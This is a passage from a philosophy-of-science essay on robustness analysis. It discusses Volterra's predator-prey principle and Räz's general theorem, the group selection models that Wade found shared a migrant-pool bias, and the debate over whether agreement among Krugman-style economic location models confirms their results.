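The objection is partly right. Weisberg and Reisman were looking for a simulation in which both species survive, which is a weaker requirement than that the principle holds. The poison could still have reduced the prey in such a simulation, but nobody knows how many more versions they would have tried if it had. The final simulation also limited population size, as two of Weisberg's three sets of equations do, so it differed from the equations less than the change of framework suggests.

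### Doubts about the model family and low-level confirmation

Houkes and Vaesen also argue that robustness analysis cannot make a family of models more credible than it was at the start. Their example comes from the economists Pier Paolo Saviotti and G. S. Mani, who in 1995 used a version of Volterra's equations to describe technologies that compete for a market. Over a range of settings, strong competition removed technologies at least as fast as new ones arrived. If we then observe types of mobile phone disappearing quickly, we cannot conclude that competition is the cause, because other models explain the spread of technologies by social learning. All of Saviotti and Mani's runs assumed competition, so the agreement among them is not evidence that competition is the cause.

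Houkes and Vaesen make the same point about predators and prey. It is less obvious there only because biologists already have good reason to think that predators affect the number of prey. Houkes and Vaesen accept, however, that if a family of models is credible on other grounds, agreement among its varied members can give some further support to a shared prediction.

They also find low-level confirmation ambiguous, because Weisberg applies it to things of very different scope. Confirmation of differential equations in general covers so many possible models that it gives no reason to trust the few that modellers examined. Confirmation of the Lotka–Volterra family is more useful, but it means the family was credible before anyone compared its members. If the confirmation supports a single model, the comparison is unnecessary.

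Weisberg could accept much of this, since he already denies that agreement confirms the theorem. But it is harder to reconcile with his claim that agreement among varied models makes it very likely that the structure exists in nature. Showing that an equation can represent a population does not show that it includes the causes that matter.

The philosopher James Justus raised a related doubt in 2012. Ecologists use robustness analysis because the systems they study are complex and uncertain, but Justus found no satisfactory reason why agreement among idealized models should add support to a result about such systems.

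Adding species can undermine the principle. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, notes that Volterra extended it to many species, but only under technical assumptions that included equal numbers of predator and prey species, and only by excluding any species that both eats and is eaten. If large fish eat small fish and small fish eat plankton, a poison that kills all three makes the small fish gain as prey and lose as predators, and it is unclear what the principle should predict. Adding predator satiation or a limit on prey growth to a two-species model does not address this problem.

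### Räz's general theorem

Räz replaced the separate equations with one general model, of a type that the biologist Georgii Gause proposed in 1934:

dV/dt = r f(V)V − p(V)P

dP/dt = p(V)P − mP

The function f describes how crowding affects the growth of the prey, and p(V) is the number of prey that each predator kills. Räz chooses units in which each prey killed produces one unit of new predators, so b disappears. He does not fix the form of either function, but his main requirements are that f never rises and p always rises as prey become more numerous. Volterra's model and both of Weisberg's additions are special cases.

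The number of predators is constant only if p(V) = m. The poison raises m, so the equilibrium number of prey must rise. The number of prey is constant only if r f(V)V = p(V)P. Since p(V) = m at equilibrium, the ratio of predators to prey, P/V, equals r f(V)/m. The poison lowers r and raises m, and f(V) does not rise, so the ratio falls.

Räz concludes that Weisberg's models are not independent. They agree because they belong to one type, and any other model of that type would agree too. This does not weaken the principle. A theorem about the whole type is better than agreement among a few examples, because it shows which assumptions the result needs. There is then no need to count models, and the remaining question is whether real predators and prey satisfy those assumptions.

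A general theorem of this sort is not always available. Räz's theorem covers only differential equations, so it does not apply to Weisberg and Reisman's simulations. Several models may also agree without a common explanation, just as π and e both have 9 as their thirteenth digit. Modellers may then be able to drop each simplification separately and keep the result, but not drop them all together. Levins's three models of niche breadth do not rule this out, since each keeps at least one of the main simplifications.

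### When the average differs from the equilibrium

Because the theorem describes an equilibrium and the principle is about averages, Räz adds a general condition that the result has biological meaning only if the average abundance of each species equals its equilibrium abundance. Volterra proved that the two are equal in his own model. They are also equal whenever the equilibrium is stable, because the populations then settle there. But Weisberg's satiation model can have limit cycles, and he gave no argument that its averages match its equilibrium.

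In that model, the average numbers do not match the equilibrium numbers. Predator births must balance predator deaths over a complete cycle. Satiated predators gain little from extra prey, so a surplus of prey does not make up for an equally large shortage. The average number of prey must therefore be higher than the equilibrium number. A poison that changes the size of the cycle can also change the averages, and the size of that change cannot be determined from the equilibrium.

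The equilibrium number of predators is r f(V)V/p(V), the total production of prey divided by the number of prey one predator kills. The stability condition that Räz uses amounts to requiring that this number fall as V rises, so a poison leaves more prey and fewer predators as long as the equilibrium stays stable. If the equilibrium is unstable, only a fall in the ratio of predators to prey is certain. In the last row of the table, for example, a poison raises m to 0.7 but lowers r only to 0.9. The equilibrium number of predators increases from 13.4 to 14.5, but prey increase proportionally more, from 35 to 60, so the ratio still falls.

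### Models in which the principle fails

The hydra effect is an increase in a population after its own death rate rises. Sieber and Hilker (2012), in *The hydra effect in predator-prey models*, found that it typically occurs in models of Gause's type whenever the populations cycle. A poison also slows the growth of the prey, which tends to reduce the number of predators, so it need not produce a hydra effect. Still, Weisberg and Reisman's claim that the poison reduces the number of predators may not hold even within the family of models that Räz's theorem covers. These models keep the two requirements on f and p but drop the stable equilibrium.

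Other failures come from changing f or p. If prey grow faster per head as they become more numerous, f rises. Räz thinks this is realistic over a limited range, especially when prey are scarce. The ratio of predators to prey can then rise after poisoning. Räz concludes that Weisberg and Reisman's broad statement is false, because negative coupling restricts only how the two species affect each other, not f.

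Räz adds that some of these models have stable equilibria, but his stability condition implies that a weak poison cannot raise the ratio at a stable equilibrium. To raise the ratio, f must rise proportionally faster than p as prey increase, but then f(V)V/p(V) also rises, which makes the equilibrium unstable. A poison could raise the ratio from one stable equilibrium to another only if it were strong enough to carry the populations across an unstable range. The principle can also fail if p falls as prey increase, for instance because large numbers of prey interfere with hunting or poison the predators that eat them.

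In all these models, a predator's catch depends on the number of prey and not on the number of other predators. The ecologists Roger Arditi and Lev Ginzburg proposed in 1989 that it should depend on the number of prey per predator, and Räz leaves open whether the principle extends to their models. The claim about prey can fail in such a model. Let R be the number of prey per predator, let each predator catch R/(1 + R), and let each catch produce one new predator. With K = 100, r = 1 and m = 0.5, the equilibrium has 50 of each species. A poison that mostly harms the prey, lowering r to 0.6 and raising m to 0.6, reduces the prey to about 33 and the predators to about 22, so the ratio of predators to prey still falls. Both equilibria are stable.

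Räz's general model, like all of Weisberg's equations, also treats the members of a species as interchangeable. Real populations contain juveniles and adults that eat, grow and die at different rates. *The impact of mortality on predator population size and stability* (2005) separates the two stages in the prey and finds that predators can increase when their death rate rises, even over large ranges of parameter values where the equilibrium is stable. A stable equilibrium therefore guarantees a fall in predators only if all prey are treated as alike. The predator's stages also matter. According to *Effects of life history and individual development on community dynamics*, higher mortality can increase the total mass of a consumer species, because the survivors spend a larger share of their food on growth and reproduction and less on staying alive.

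These models also have better experimental support. Sieber and Hilker noted in 2012 that there was almost no evidence of hydra effects in natural or laboratory populations, although standard models produce them easily. *When less is more*, a later review, reports that experiments mostly show increases in one life stage after mortality rises. It concludes that the evidence supports only models with separate stages.

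The Volterra principle also assumes that the poison acts continuously. *On the paradox of pesticides* (2013) adds sprays at particular moments to the Lotka–Volterra equations. A single spray leaves r and m unchanged, so the averages return to their old values, but it moves the populations onto a different cycle. If both species are numerous when the crop is sprayed, the new cycle can be smaller. At other times it can be larger, and the pest may then exceed the level at which it damages the crop, even if the spray killed no predators.

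## Group selection models that shared a hidden bias

Wimsatt's main example of illusory robustness comes from a dispute about group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because it helps groups outlast or outgrow other groups. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that some animals breed less than they could, which keeps their group from outstripping its food supply. A restrained group might survive when others starve. Within each group, though, animals that breed freely leave more offspring, so individual selection works against restraint.

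The biologist George Williams replied in 1966 that most apparent benefits to groups are by-products. Earthworms improve the soil by digesting it, but their need for food is enough to explain why they have a gut. Most of the mathematical models of the 1960s and 1970s seemed to support Williams, because group selection could occur in them only under extreme conditions that biologists thought were rare in nature.

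### The haystack model

John Maynard Smith published one of the most influential of these models in 1964. Hey (2011) sets out its mathematics in *Meta-heuristic Strategies in Scientific Judgment*. In the model, mice live in a field and breed only in haystacks. One pair settles in each stack, and their descendants breed there until the farmer clears the stacks at harvest. The mice then mix in the field, pair off at random and move into the next year's stacks. If either founder of a stack is selfish, selfish mice replace any altruists there before harvest. Two altruist founders produce a purely altruist stack, which yields 1 + b times as many mice as a selfish one.

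Suppose that b is 1, so that a selfish stack yields 10 mice and an altruist stack 20. If altruists hold 50 of 100 stacks, the field contains 1,000 altruists and 500 selfish mice after harvest. Two-thirds of the mice are altruists, but only 4/9 of random pairs consist of two altruists, so altruists hold about 44 stacks the next year and 38 the year after. In this model, their share grows only if it already exceeds 1/b². Even if altruist stacks yield three times as many mice as selfish ones (b = 2), altruists decline unless they start with more than a quarter of the stacks, so a new, rare altruistic trait would die out.

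Maynard Smith also tried a version in which some altruists mate only with each other. When 80% of them did so, altruism spread easily, but he doubted that many species live in small groups that never interbreed. In 1976 he described the sceptical view of group selection as orthodox.

### Wade's beetle experiments

Michael Wade tested group selection on living populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, and published the results in 1976 and 1977. As Hey describes the design, Wade set up 192 populations of 16 adults each and divided them equally among four treatments. After 37 days, long enough for an egg to become an adult, he counted the adults in every population and founded the next generation:

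- In the high treatment, he took the population with the most adults and split it into as many new groups of 16 as it could fill. He went on to the second largest, and so on, until he had 48 new populations.
- In the low treatment, he did the same but started with the smallest population.
- In the random treatment, he chose the parent populations by chance.
- In the control, each population founded exactly one successor, from 16 of its adults taken at random, so no population could leave more descendants than another.

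Wade ran the experiment for nine generations. By the third, populations in the high treatment averaged over 40 more adults than the control, and those in the low treatment averaged 30 fewer. By the fifth, the high treatment was more than 100 adults ahead. The random treatment also began to rise slowly above the control in the fourth generation, probably because a large population could fill more new groups when it was picked at random.

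The trait under selection, the number of adult beetles, is a property of the whole population. Wimsatt reports that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction over a wide range of conditions, which seemed to contradict every existing model.

Wade's results contradict the models less directly than they seem to. The models also implied that isolation favours group selection, and Wade's populations were completely isolated. He chose which groups would reproduce, and selection in nature may be less strict. But his experiment showed that groups of beetles can differ in ways their descendant groups inherit, and that selection among groups can produce large changes within a few generations.

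### Five shared assumptions

The result led Wade to examine the models themselves. Of the twelve he reviewed in 1978, seven described separate groups that exchange migrants, and five described a single interbreeding population whose members spend part of their lives in smaller groups. The models mostly made different simplifications, but five assumptions recurred. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them.

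| Shared assumption | How it weakens group selection |
|---|---|
| One gene determines how well a group does | Groups cannot differ in their combinations of interacting genes |
| Colonists come from a pool that mixes migrants from every group | New groups lose most of the differences between the old ones |
| A group's size does not affect how many migrants it sends out | A group gains nothing by growing |
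| Groups come to differ mainly by genetic drift, or chance changes in gene frequency | Large differences arise only in small groups with little migration |
| Individual selection opposes group selection | Traits that benefit both the individual and the group drop out of the analysis |

Wimsatt considers all five assumptions unrealistic and thinks each one alone has a strong effect against group selection. The assumption about migrant numbers, for example, allows groups to differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, and differences in reproduction matter far more to selection. Wade's experiments counted against the first assumption, because the traits that responded to selection depended on many genes. They also counted against the last, because the high and low treatments selected in opposite directions and individual selection cannot have opposed both. But the last assumption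 was reasonable for breeding restraint, the trait that began the dispute, because individual selection does oppose it.

### Migrant pools and propagule pools

The assumption about colonists biased the models most. *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species* (Slatkin 1977) compares two extreme ways to found a new group. In a migrant pool, the founders are a random sample from all existing groups, while in a propagule pool they all come from a single existing group.

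Suppose a gene has a helpful version, which makes up 90% of the copies in half the groups and 10% in the other half. Ten animals, each carrying two copies of the gene, start each new group. With a propagule pool, the new groups cluster around 90% and 10%, with a sampling error of about 7 percentage points. With a migrant pool, every founder comes from a mixture in which the helpful version makes up 50%, so the new groups cluster around 50%, with a sampling error of about 11 points. By Slatkin's formulas, the variance between groups stays at about 0.16 with the propagule pool but falls from 0.16 to 0.0125 with the migrant pool, so one round of mixing removes more than nine-tenths of the variation that group selection needs.

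The same change reverses the haystack model's result. If both founders of each stack come from a single old stack, and stacks contribute in proportion to the mice they yield, altruists who start with 50 stacks hold 67 the next year and 80 the year after. Under these conditions, altruists increase for any b above zero.

Real colonization probably falls between the two extremes, as Wade acknowledged. Suppose a selfish mouse replaces one of the founders in a fifth of the stacks that would otherwise be altruist. With b = 1, altruists then settle at 60% of the stacks. If the replacement happens in at least half of the stacks that would otherwise be altruist, altruists die out. The outcome therefore depends on how much migrants mix, which the models had fixed at its maximum.

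In another of Slatkin's models, new mutations supply the variation and all migrants come from other groups in the collection. Frequent extinction and recolonization then make groups more alike under either scheme, including the propagule pool, because the descendants of a few groups can take over many sites.

### Why the bias went unnoticed

Modellers who supported group selection made the same unfavourable assumptions as sceptics, so hostility to the idea cannot explain the agreement. Wimsatt thought it too improbable to be chance and attributed it to shared heuristics, which are rules of thumb that save effort but don't guarantee a correct answer. A heuristic produces systematic errors, so people who use the same one tend to go wrong in the same direction.

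One of these heuristics is to simplify a system's environment before simplifying the system itself. Wimsatt, in a passage quoted in American Scientist, observes that even fairly complicated models often treat a system as isolated or its surroundings as constant. This is often a sensible way to start. But if a biologist takes the individual animal as the system, the animal's group and all the other groups become part of the environment. Simplifying the environment then removes the barriers between groups and the lines of descent from old groups to new ones, as the migrant pool does.

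Wimsatt also thought that biologists saw groups as collections of individuals rather than as things that reproduce. The migrant pool amounts to an extreme form of blending inheritance, in which offspring are averages of their parents. Fisher had shown in 1930 that blending makes evolution practically impossible. Geneticists accepted this problem in models of groups, although they would have noticed it at once in a model of organisms.

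Copying and convenience could explain part of the coincidence more simply. Hey reports that five of the later models elaborated Maynard Smith's mathematical structure. The migrant pool also made the calculations easier, because the expected gene frequency in every new group equals the frequency in the pool. The assumption could therefore have spread whatever the modellers thought about groups, although Wimsatt's account helps to explain why so few of them questioned it.

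### The sceptics after Wade

Many biologists remained sceptical of group selection. Sterelny, in *Return of the Group*, notes that nobody had claimed it was impossible, only that it needs very special conditions. If rabbits that restrain their breeding live in separate groups from those that don't, a few migrants or mutants that breed freely can still exploit the restraint of the others. Groups also usually differ less than individuals do and often last for many generations, so selection among them is slow, according to lecture slides from the University of Utah. These arguments require some migration, but not complete mixing.

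Evidence from nature is also harder to interpret than evidence from the laboratory. According to *The demise of group selection* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), group selection has explained almost nothing about nature. Supporters often cite the myxoma virus in rabbits, where a milder strain displaced a deadlier, faster-growing one because it kept its hosts alive longer and so had more time to infect others. David Sloan Wilson interprets this as group selection among the virus populations in different rabbits, but the philosopher Robert Wilson objects that a hutch of rabbits, or a cluster of hutches, could equally count as the group.

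The laboratory evidence has grown stronger. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes a review by Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, which found that group selection had been effective in every laboratory experiment. But experiments can share assumptions too. If the experimenter always chooses the parent groups and keeps them apart, which nobody does in the wild, agreement among the results is weak evidence about wild populations.

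Some of the remaining disagreement is about what to call group selection. Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) argued that suitable models in which groups produce new groups identify a separate group-level process, but models in which groups merely affect their members' fitness do not. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, objects that researchers unnecessarily apply the label to newer models, many of which rest on restrictive assumptions. Another approach, kin selection, explains altruism by its benefits to relatives who carry the same genes. Lion, Jansen and Day, in *Evolution in structured populations*, argue that the debate between the two approaches often confuses a biological process with the mathematics that describes it.

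The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* describes two schools that mostly ask different questions. One tries to explain adaptations, often using kin selection. The other measures evolutionary change, for instance by testing whether a group's properties predict its members' success after accounting for the members' own traits. Biologists still disagree about how often group selection matters in nature, though whether it can work is no longer the main issue.

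### What exposed the assumption

Wade had reason to doubt the models because of an experiment that did not rely on the migrant pool, and he found the fault by listing their assumptions. A thirteenth model with the same pool would probably have given the same result as the other twelve. The modellers had already tried a range of approaches. Bruce Levin and William Kilmer used a computer simulation in 1974, and five of the models changed the basic structure of the population. Levins, who had recommended comparing models with different simplifications, published one of the twelve in 1970, and Slatkin lists it among those that used the migrant pool.

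Modellers could have found the problem mathematically if they had varied the right assumption. Maynard Smith's calculation with selective mating came close, since it showed that altruism spreads when altruists mostly colonise haystacks together. He set that result aside because he thought the necessary isolation was rare in nature, a claim about animals that his equations could not support. Levin and Kilmer's own model was unfavourable to group selection, but they declined to reject the hypothesis because they held that rejection should rest on empirical evidence, and nobody had measured most of the quantities that mattered.

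Orzack and Sober cite the episode as evidence that there is no principled way to tell real robustness from illusory robustness, while Wimsatt cites it as an example of how scientists tell them apart. The history gives each side some support, since the agreement of the twelve models did not reveal the fault, but Wade still found it.

Even then, Wade had shown only that the conclusion about group selection depended on how animals colonize new sites. Wynne-Edwards had pointed out that salmon return to breed in the stream where they hatched, which is very unlike a migrant pool. But Wade acknowledged in 1978 that biologists had not systematically studied colonization in natural populations, so neither the beetle experiments nor the models could show where most species fall between the migrant pool and the propagule pool.

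## Trade and location models in economics

Economists can rarely experiment on whole regions as Wade did on groups of beetles, so they rely more on comparing models. In 1991 Paul Krugman published a model of why industry gathers in some regions and not others, and for years afterwards other economists replaced its unrealistic parts to see what would change. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) used this work to argue that agreement among models can justifiably raise confidence in a result. The dispute that followed is mostly about what the models would have to be independent of for this to hold, and whether they ever are.

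### The core–periphery model

Krugman's model has two identical regions. Farmers are split evenly between them and cannot move, but manufacturing workers can. Each manufacturing firm makes its own variety of product, which gives it some power over its price, and consumers like variety. Firms also have economies of scale, so their cost per unit falls as they produce more. Without economies of scale, a firm could split its production between the regions instead of choosing one. Manufactured goods are costly to ship, but shipping food is free.

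A region with more firms has more workers, who are also customers, so firms that locate there save on transport to their largest market. Workers there also pay less for goods. Both effects encourage industry to concentrate in one region. But firms in the crowded region face more competition, and farmers in the other region still buy manufactured goods, which encourages firms to spread out. If the effects that favor concentration are stronger, one region becomes an industrial core and the other a periphery.

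To see when a core can last, suppose all industry is in region 1 and ask whether a worker would gain by leaving. Let μ be the share of income that people spend on manufactured goods, and T the number of units a firm must ship for one to arrive. The quantity σ measures how readily consumers switch between varieties, so a low σ means strong market power, and in this model it also means strong economies of scale. If ω is the real wage in region 2 divided by the real wage in region 1, then

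ω^σ = T^(−μσ) × [(1 + μ)/2 × T^(1−σ) + (1 − μ)/2 × T^(σ−1)]

The factor outside the brackets represents the higher cost of living in region 2, which imports its manufactured goods. Inside the brackets, the first term represents sales back to region 1, which transport costs reduce, and the second represents sales within region 2, where transport costs keep competitors out. The core lasts as long as ω is below 1. The table uses μ = 0.4 and σ = 5.

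| Units shipped for one to arrive (T) | Real wage of a worker who leaves, relative to the core (ω) | Does the core last? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 1.7 | 0.98 | Yes |
| 2.1 | 1.06 | No |

Weaker market power also breaks up the core. With T at 1.5, increasing σ from 5 to 10 raises ω from 0.94 to 1.09. The model's main result is that industry concentrates when economies of scale are high, market power is strong and transport costs are low.

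The model also implies that a small fall in transport costs can tip an evenly spread industry into complete concentration. With the values in the table, an even spread is stable when T is above about 1.63, and a core is stable when T is below about 1.81. Between those values either pattern can last, so the location of industry can depend on history, and a temporary shock can move it permanently.

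### What later models changed

Krugman made several assumptions mainly to make the model solvable. Consumers have a utility function with constant elasticity of substitution, which means that σ is the same at all quantities and prices. Skilled labour is the only input to manufacturing. Transport costs have an "iceberg" form, in which part of each shipment melts on the way, so that the model doesn't need a transport industry. The formula contains powers of T because iceberg costs multiply the price of an imported good by T, and constant elasticity turns that into a change in spending by a factor of T^(1−σ).

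A critic could therefore suspect that iceberg transport costs and a convenient utility function produce the concentration. In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues replaced them with linear transport costs and a quadratic utility function, under which firms' prices depend on where their competitors are. The main result still held. It also held in the "footloose entrepreneur" models of 2003 to 2007, in which firms employ both skilled and unskilled labour.

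The other two results were less robust. The 2002 model still produces the sudden jump but not the dependence on history. Diego Puga had already found in 1999 that the jump becomes a gradual transition if the growing region gets congested or if firms differ. Someone who knew only Krugman's model would have had no reason to trust these two results less than the main one.

In 2004 Ottaviano and Jacques-François Thisse added a cost of shipping food to the model. Industry still concentrates at intermediate transport costs for manufactured goods if this cost is low, but stays dispersed if it is high. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the main result, because expensive food transport is a real force against concentration that Krugman had left out.

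### Three kinds of assumption

That judgement depends on a distinction between three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions state the causal mechanism the modeller wants to make claims about. In Krugman's model, they are economies of scale, imperfect competition, transport costs, and a mixture of mobile and immobile activities. Galilean assumptions, such as free transport of food, remove other causes so that the mechanism can work alone. Tractability assumptions, such as melting shipments, only make the mathematics possible. One line of a model can contain more than one kind. "Transport has an iceberg cost" combines the substantial assumption that goods are costly to ship with a false tractability assumption about how the cost arises.

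If a result disappears when the modeller relaxes a Galilean assumption, economists may have discovered another cause, but a result that disappears when the modeller changes a tractability assumption was probably an artefact. Often the modeller can only replace a tractability assumption with another false one. Nobody knows, for example, whether quadratic utility is more realistic than constant elasticity.

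The argument for robustness starts from the fact that economists trust some of these assumptions more than others. They have good reason to believe that shipping is costly and none to believe that goods melt. If the result might depend on the melting, evidence about real transport costs does little to support it. Deriving the same result with linear costs makes that dependence less likely, so confidence in the result can rest on the assumptions that economists have reason to believe. The derivation uses no new data, and Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that it is not empirical confirmation. They also accept that it is worthless if the substantial assumptions have no empirical merit. Unlike Levins, they do not ask modellers to exhaust the alternatives, because they think the benefit comes in degrees.

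They still need some form of independence, since two tractability assumptions might cause the same error. They require that the modeller have no positive reason to believe that if one assumption causes a certain error, the other does too. In terms of probability, given that the result is correct, whether it follows from the core with iceberg costs should be roughly independent of whether it follows from the core with linear costs. A derivation either exists or does not, so these probabilities describe the modeller's uncertainty before doing the mathematics.

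Having no reason to suspect a shared error is weak evidence that there isn't one. The biologists who used the migrant pool in their models did not suspect one until Wade's experiments with beetles.

### Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objections

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in 2011 that robustness analysis helps researchers discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. They first objected that robust theorems cannot specify causal mechanisms, because modellers who show that one false assumption is harmless still rely on all the others. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's example was Henry Horn's model of forest succession. Horn checked the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces a dead one, but not the model's other false assumptions. They considered a robust theorem only a template of the form "some factor may cause some behaviour in some situation", and argued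 that researchers have to fill in the situation and the conditions from evidence about a particular case.

In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh presents a related worry as a dilemma. The assumption that replaces a troublesome idealization is either true or another idealization. If it is true, the modeller could have used it from the start and did not need robustness analysis. If it is another idealization, the modeller has to worry about that one instead.

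Their other objection was that models are rarely independent. Economists choose assumptions they expect to yield the theorem, often from the same standard set. A result may therefore be robust only because every model uses the same framework.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answered that if a model had to be free of false assumptions to represent a cause, no model would. By that standard, a model with a slightly wrong gravitational constant would not represent gravity. They also pointed out that iceberg and linear costs need to be independent only in their false parts, the melting and the straight line. Both costs rise with distance, but that shared assumption is realistic.

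They conceded that a couple of alternatives from one economist's toolbox are not independent evidence. They expected the profession to do better than any individual, because economists have different backgrounds and can gain by showing that a rival's result is fragile. They did not know whether publication favours models that confirm important theorems, but thought the opposite more likely.

The reply deals with the demand for perfectly true models. It also answers part of Odenbaugh's dilemma, because replacing one falsehood with a different one shows that the result didn't need the first. The argument from incentives is less convincing, because supporters of group selection had a strong incentive to look for a model in which it worked, and they still used the migrant pool. Kuorikoski and colleagues partly accept the worry about frameworks. They write that no amount of robustness analysis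 will help a field that never questions some of its core assumptions, but they do not believe economics is such a field.

### Harris on scales and models

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, thought earlier critics had conceded too much by suggesting that independence fails only in practice. She challenges the intuition that agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the result were false.

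The intuition works for bathroom scales. Suppose someone steps on several scales from different manufacturers and all of them show 300 pounds. One scale might be faulty, but different faults in all of them would be unlikely to produce the same wrong number. If the person weighs 300 pounds, the agreement is expected, because the weight causes each reading. This inference assumes that the scales share no systematic error.

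The location of factories does not affect an economist's derivation the way an object's weight affects the reading on a scale. Even if industry does concentrate, that does not explain why a model with melting shipments and a model with quadratic utility both imply that it will. To treat their agreement as evidence, as we do with scales, the modeller needs a further reason to think that both models are adequate for this question despite their false assumptions. Harris thinks modellers have to justify this case by case.

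Harris also finds the conclusion that "R depends on C" ambiguous. As a claim about models, it means that every model in some class that contains the core C implies the result R. If the class includes only the models economists have examined, the claim just repeats what they found, and if it is larger, someone has to specify which models belong to it. As a claim about the world, it means that real industry concentrates because of economies of scale, transport costs and the rest of the mechanism. Harris objects that Kuorikoski and colleagues move from the first claim to the second without an argument, even though that step is what is in dispute. Separate evidence for C only partly fills this gap, because economists may know that real firms have economies of scale and pay for transport without knowing whether these forces are strong enough to move real factories.

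### Why a shared core breaks independence

Harris argues that the independence condition fails because the models share a core. Suppose an economist knows that industry in some country is concentrated, but has not yet derived anything. She thinks there is an even chance that the core tends to produce concentration in models. Each model will give the result with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it does not, so she initially expects the second model to give the result with probability 0.5. Once the first model has given it, she is 90% confident that the core tends to produce concentration, and her probability for the second model rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Independence would require it to stay at 0.5. With scales, the probability would hardly move, because we already know that scales are built to show weight.

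The calculation is the same even if industry is actually spread out, because the derivations are only mathematics. Unless the economist has another reason to expect the models to match the facts, their agreement is evidence about what the core implies, not about where factories are located.

Schupbach had already objected that models with shared flaws tend to go wrong together. Harris considers her own objection stronger because it applies even to models with no false assumption in common. But Schupbach's form of dependence weakens the evidence more, because it is the source of the 1/s ceiling. The theorem that Kuorikoski and colleagues borrowed from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's work on unreliable instruments excludes this dependence. It assumes that an unreliable instrument gives random readings, which amounts to setting the shared-failure probability s to zero.

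Harris then repairs the argument. Let h be the hypothesis that, in the actual world, R causally depends on C. The revised condition is that the models' results are independent given h, and also given that h is false. This is more plausible because someone who already believes h expects any model with the core to give R, so seeing one model do so adds little to her expectation that another will. If each result supports h separately, a theorem by Branden Fitelson then implies that together they support it more than either does alone.

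Harris thinks the repaired argument fails too, because models that differ in one tractability assumption usually share many others, so a success with one still makes a success with the next more likely. The only exceptions may be models from entirely different frameworks, such as Weisberg and Reisman's simulation of individual predators and prey, and these are rare.

Rival tractability assumptions can also be dependent in the opposite direction. Suppose that at most one of the iceberg and linear forms describes transport costs adequately. For someone who believes h, deriving R with iceberg costs suggests that the iceberg form is adequate and the linear form is not, which lowers the probability that the linear model will give R. Both this effect and shared assumptions violate independence, but only shared assumptions make it easier for models to agree by mistake.

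Harris ends with a doubt about Galilean assumptions. If every predator in a set of models has an unlimited appetite, the robust theorem concerns predators that don't exist, however many tractability assumptions the modellers vary. The same doubt applies to Krugman's result, which assumes free transport of food, and the 2004 model showed that this assumption matters. Harris claims that independence rarely, if ever, explains the value of agreement between models, but does not claim that such agreement is always worthless.

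### Replies that give up independence

*Derivational Robustness and Independence* uses Harris's objection to defend robustness analysis. If deriving R with iceberg costs makes the economist expect to derive it with linear costs, it does so by making her more confident that the core assumptions yield R. This is the benefit that Kuorikoski and colleagues wanted, and it doesn't require the models to be independent. It requires only that she first suspected that R depended on the iceberg assumption and then found that R follows without it. If she never suspected this, she gains almost nothing from the second derivation.

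This modest gain requires no assumption about shared error. But even the strict condition for high confidence, that R needs none of the false assumptions, may not rule out such error. R might follow when transport costs are iceberg or linear but fail when they take any other form. R would then need neither form in particular, but it would still need one of the two, and real transport costs may take neither. Levins's argument had the same gap when the variable parts of his models did not cover all the alternatives.

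Lehtinen reports a more basic problem that Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised in 2025. Standard Bayesian theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical truth, including which assumptions imply R. Deriving R therefore teaches this reasoner nothing and cannot raise any probability. Lehtinen replies that real modellers do not know in advance what their assumptions imply, and proposes that for such modellers, deriving R from a new set of assumptions that includes X should raise the probability that X is needed for R, while deriving R without X should lower it.

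These rules concern only logical implication. Lehtinen brings in data through indirect confirmation, which works when the same assumptions produce both a result that researchers have observed and one that they have not. Suppose the core–periphery models imply the present concentration of factories and also predict the effect of a new motorway. If both results depend on the same core assumptions, evidence for the first supports the second. Both results have to be robust. If only the first is, the prediction about the motorway might still depend on the assumption that shipments melt in transit, in which case the evidence about present factories would not support it.

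A false assumption shared by every model limits this support, because the evidence then favours the core and that assumption together. McLoone objected separately that a combination containing a known falsehood has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Lehtinen answers that modellers may have background reasons to think the result does not depend on the falsehood, but calls this only a preliminary outline. The account therefore has to assume that any shared error is probably irrelevant, and agreement among the models does not show this. Lehtinen accepts that overall confidence may stay low. Support can disappear if someone later derives the observed result without the core.

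In a Bayesian account first published in 2022, Lorenzo Casini and Jürgen Landes argue that robustness can provide confirmation even when the auxiliary assumptions do not vary. According to Lehtinen, they extend to models the finding that repeating an experiment with the same instrument can be more useful than switching to a new one, because repetition shows how reliable the instrument is. Lehtinen objects that deriving the same result again from the same assumptions adds no information. Repetition exposes errors that vary between trials, but a false assumption has the same effect every time, so the extension works only if such shared error is unlikely.

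### Agreement as elimination

Schupbach's own account replaces independence with the elimination of rival explanations. A new result supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts it and some rival that explains the earlier results predicts that it will not occur. For example, Brown saw the same motion in powdered minerals as in pollen, which ruled out the idea that a sexual drive in pollen caused it.

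Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this for experiments but argues that it fails for models with incompatible assumptions. The truth of a result R cannot by itself explain why two models yield R, so the hypothesis must be that R is true and that both models are adequate to detect it other than by luck. If the modeller thinks the difference between the models matters, at most one of them can be adequate, so the hypothesis has probability zero. If she thinks the difference doesn't matter, she already expects both models to give the same result, and no rival hypothesis predicts that they will disagree.

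Harris illustrates the two cases with a detective who questions people in a room. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. Further testimony is worthless in Room B but can be valuable in Room A. If the detective knows that one person in Room A is a witness and has no reason to suspect collusion, each further person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness, whoever it is, would name that suspect too. Schupbach's account does not cover this case, because the people in Room A cannot all be witnesses.

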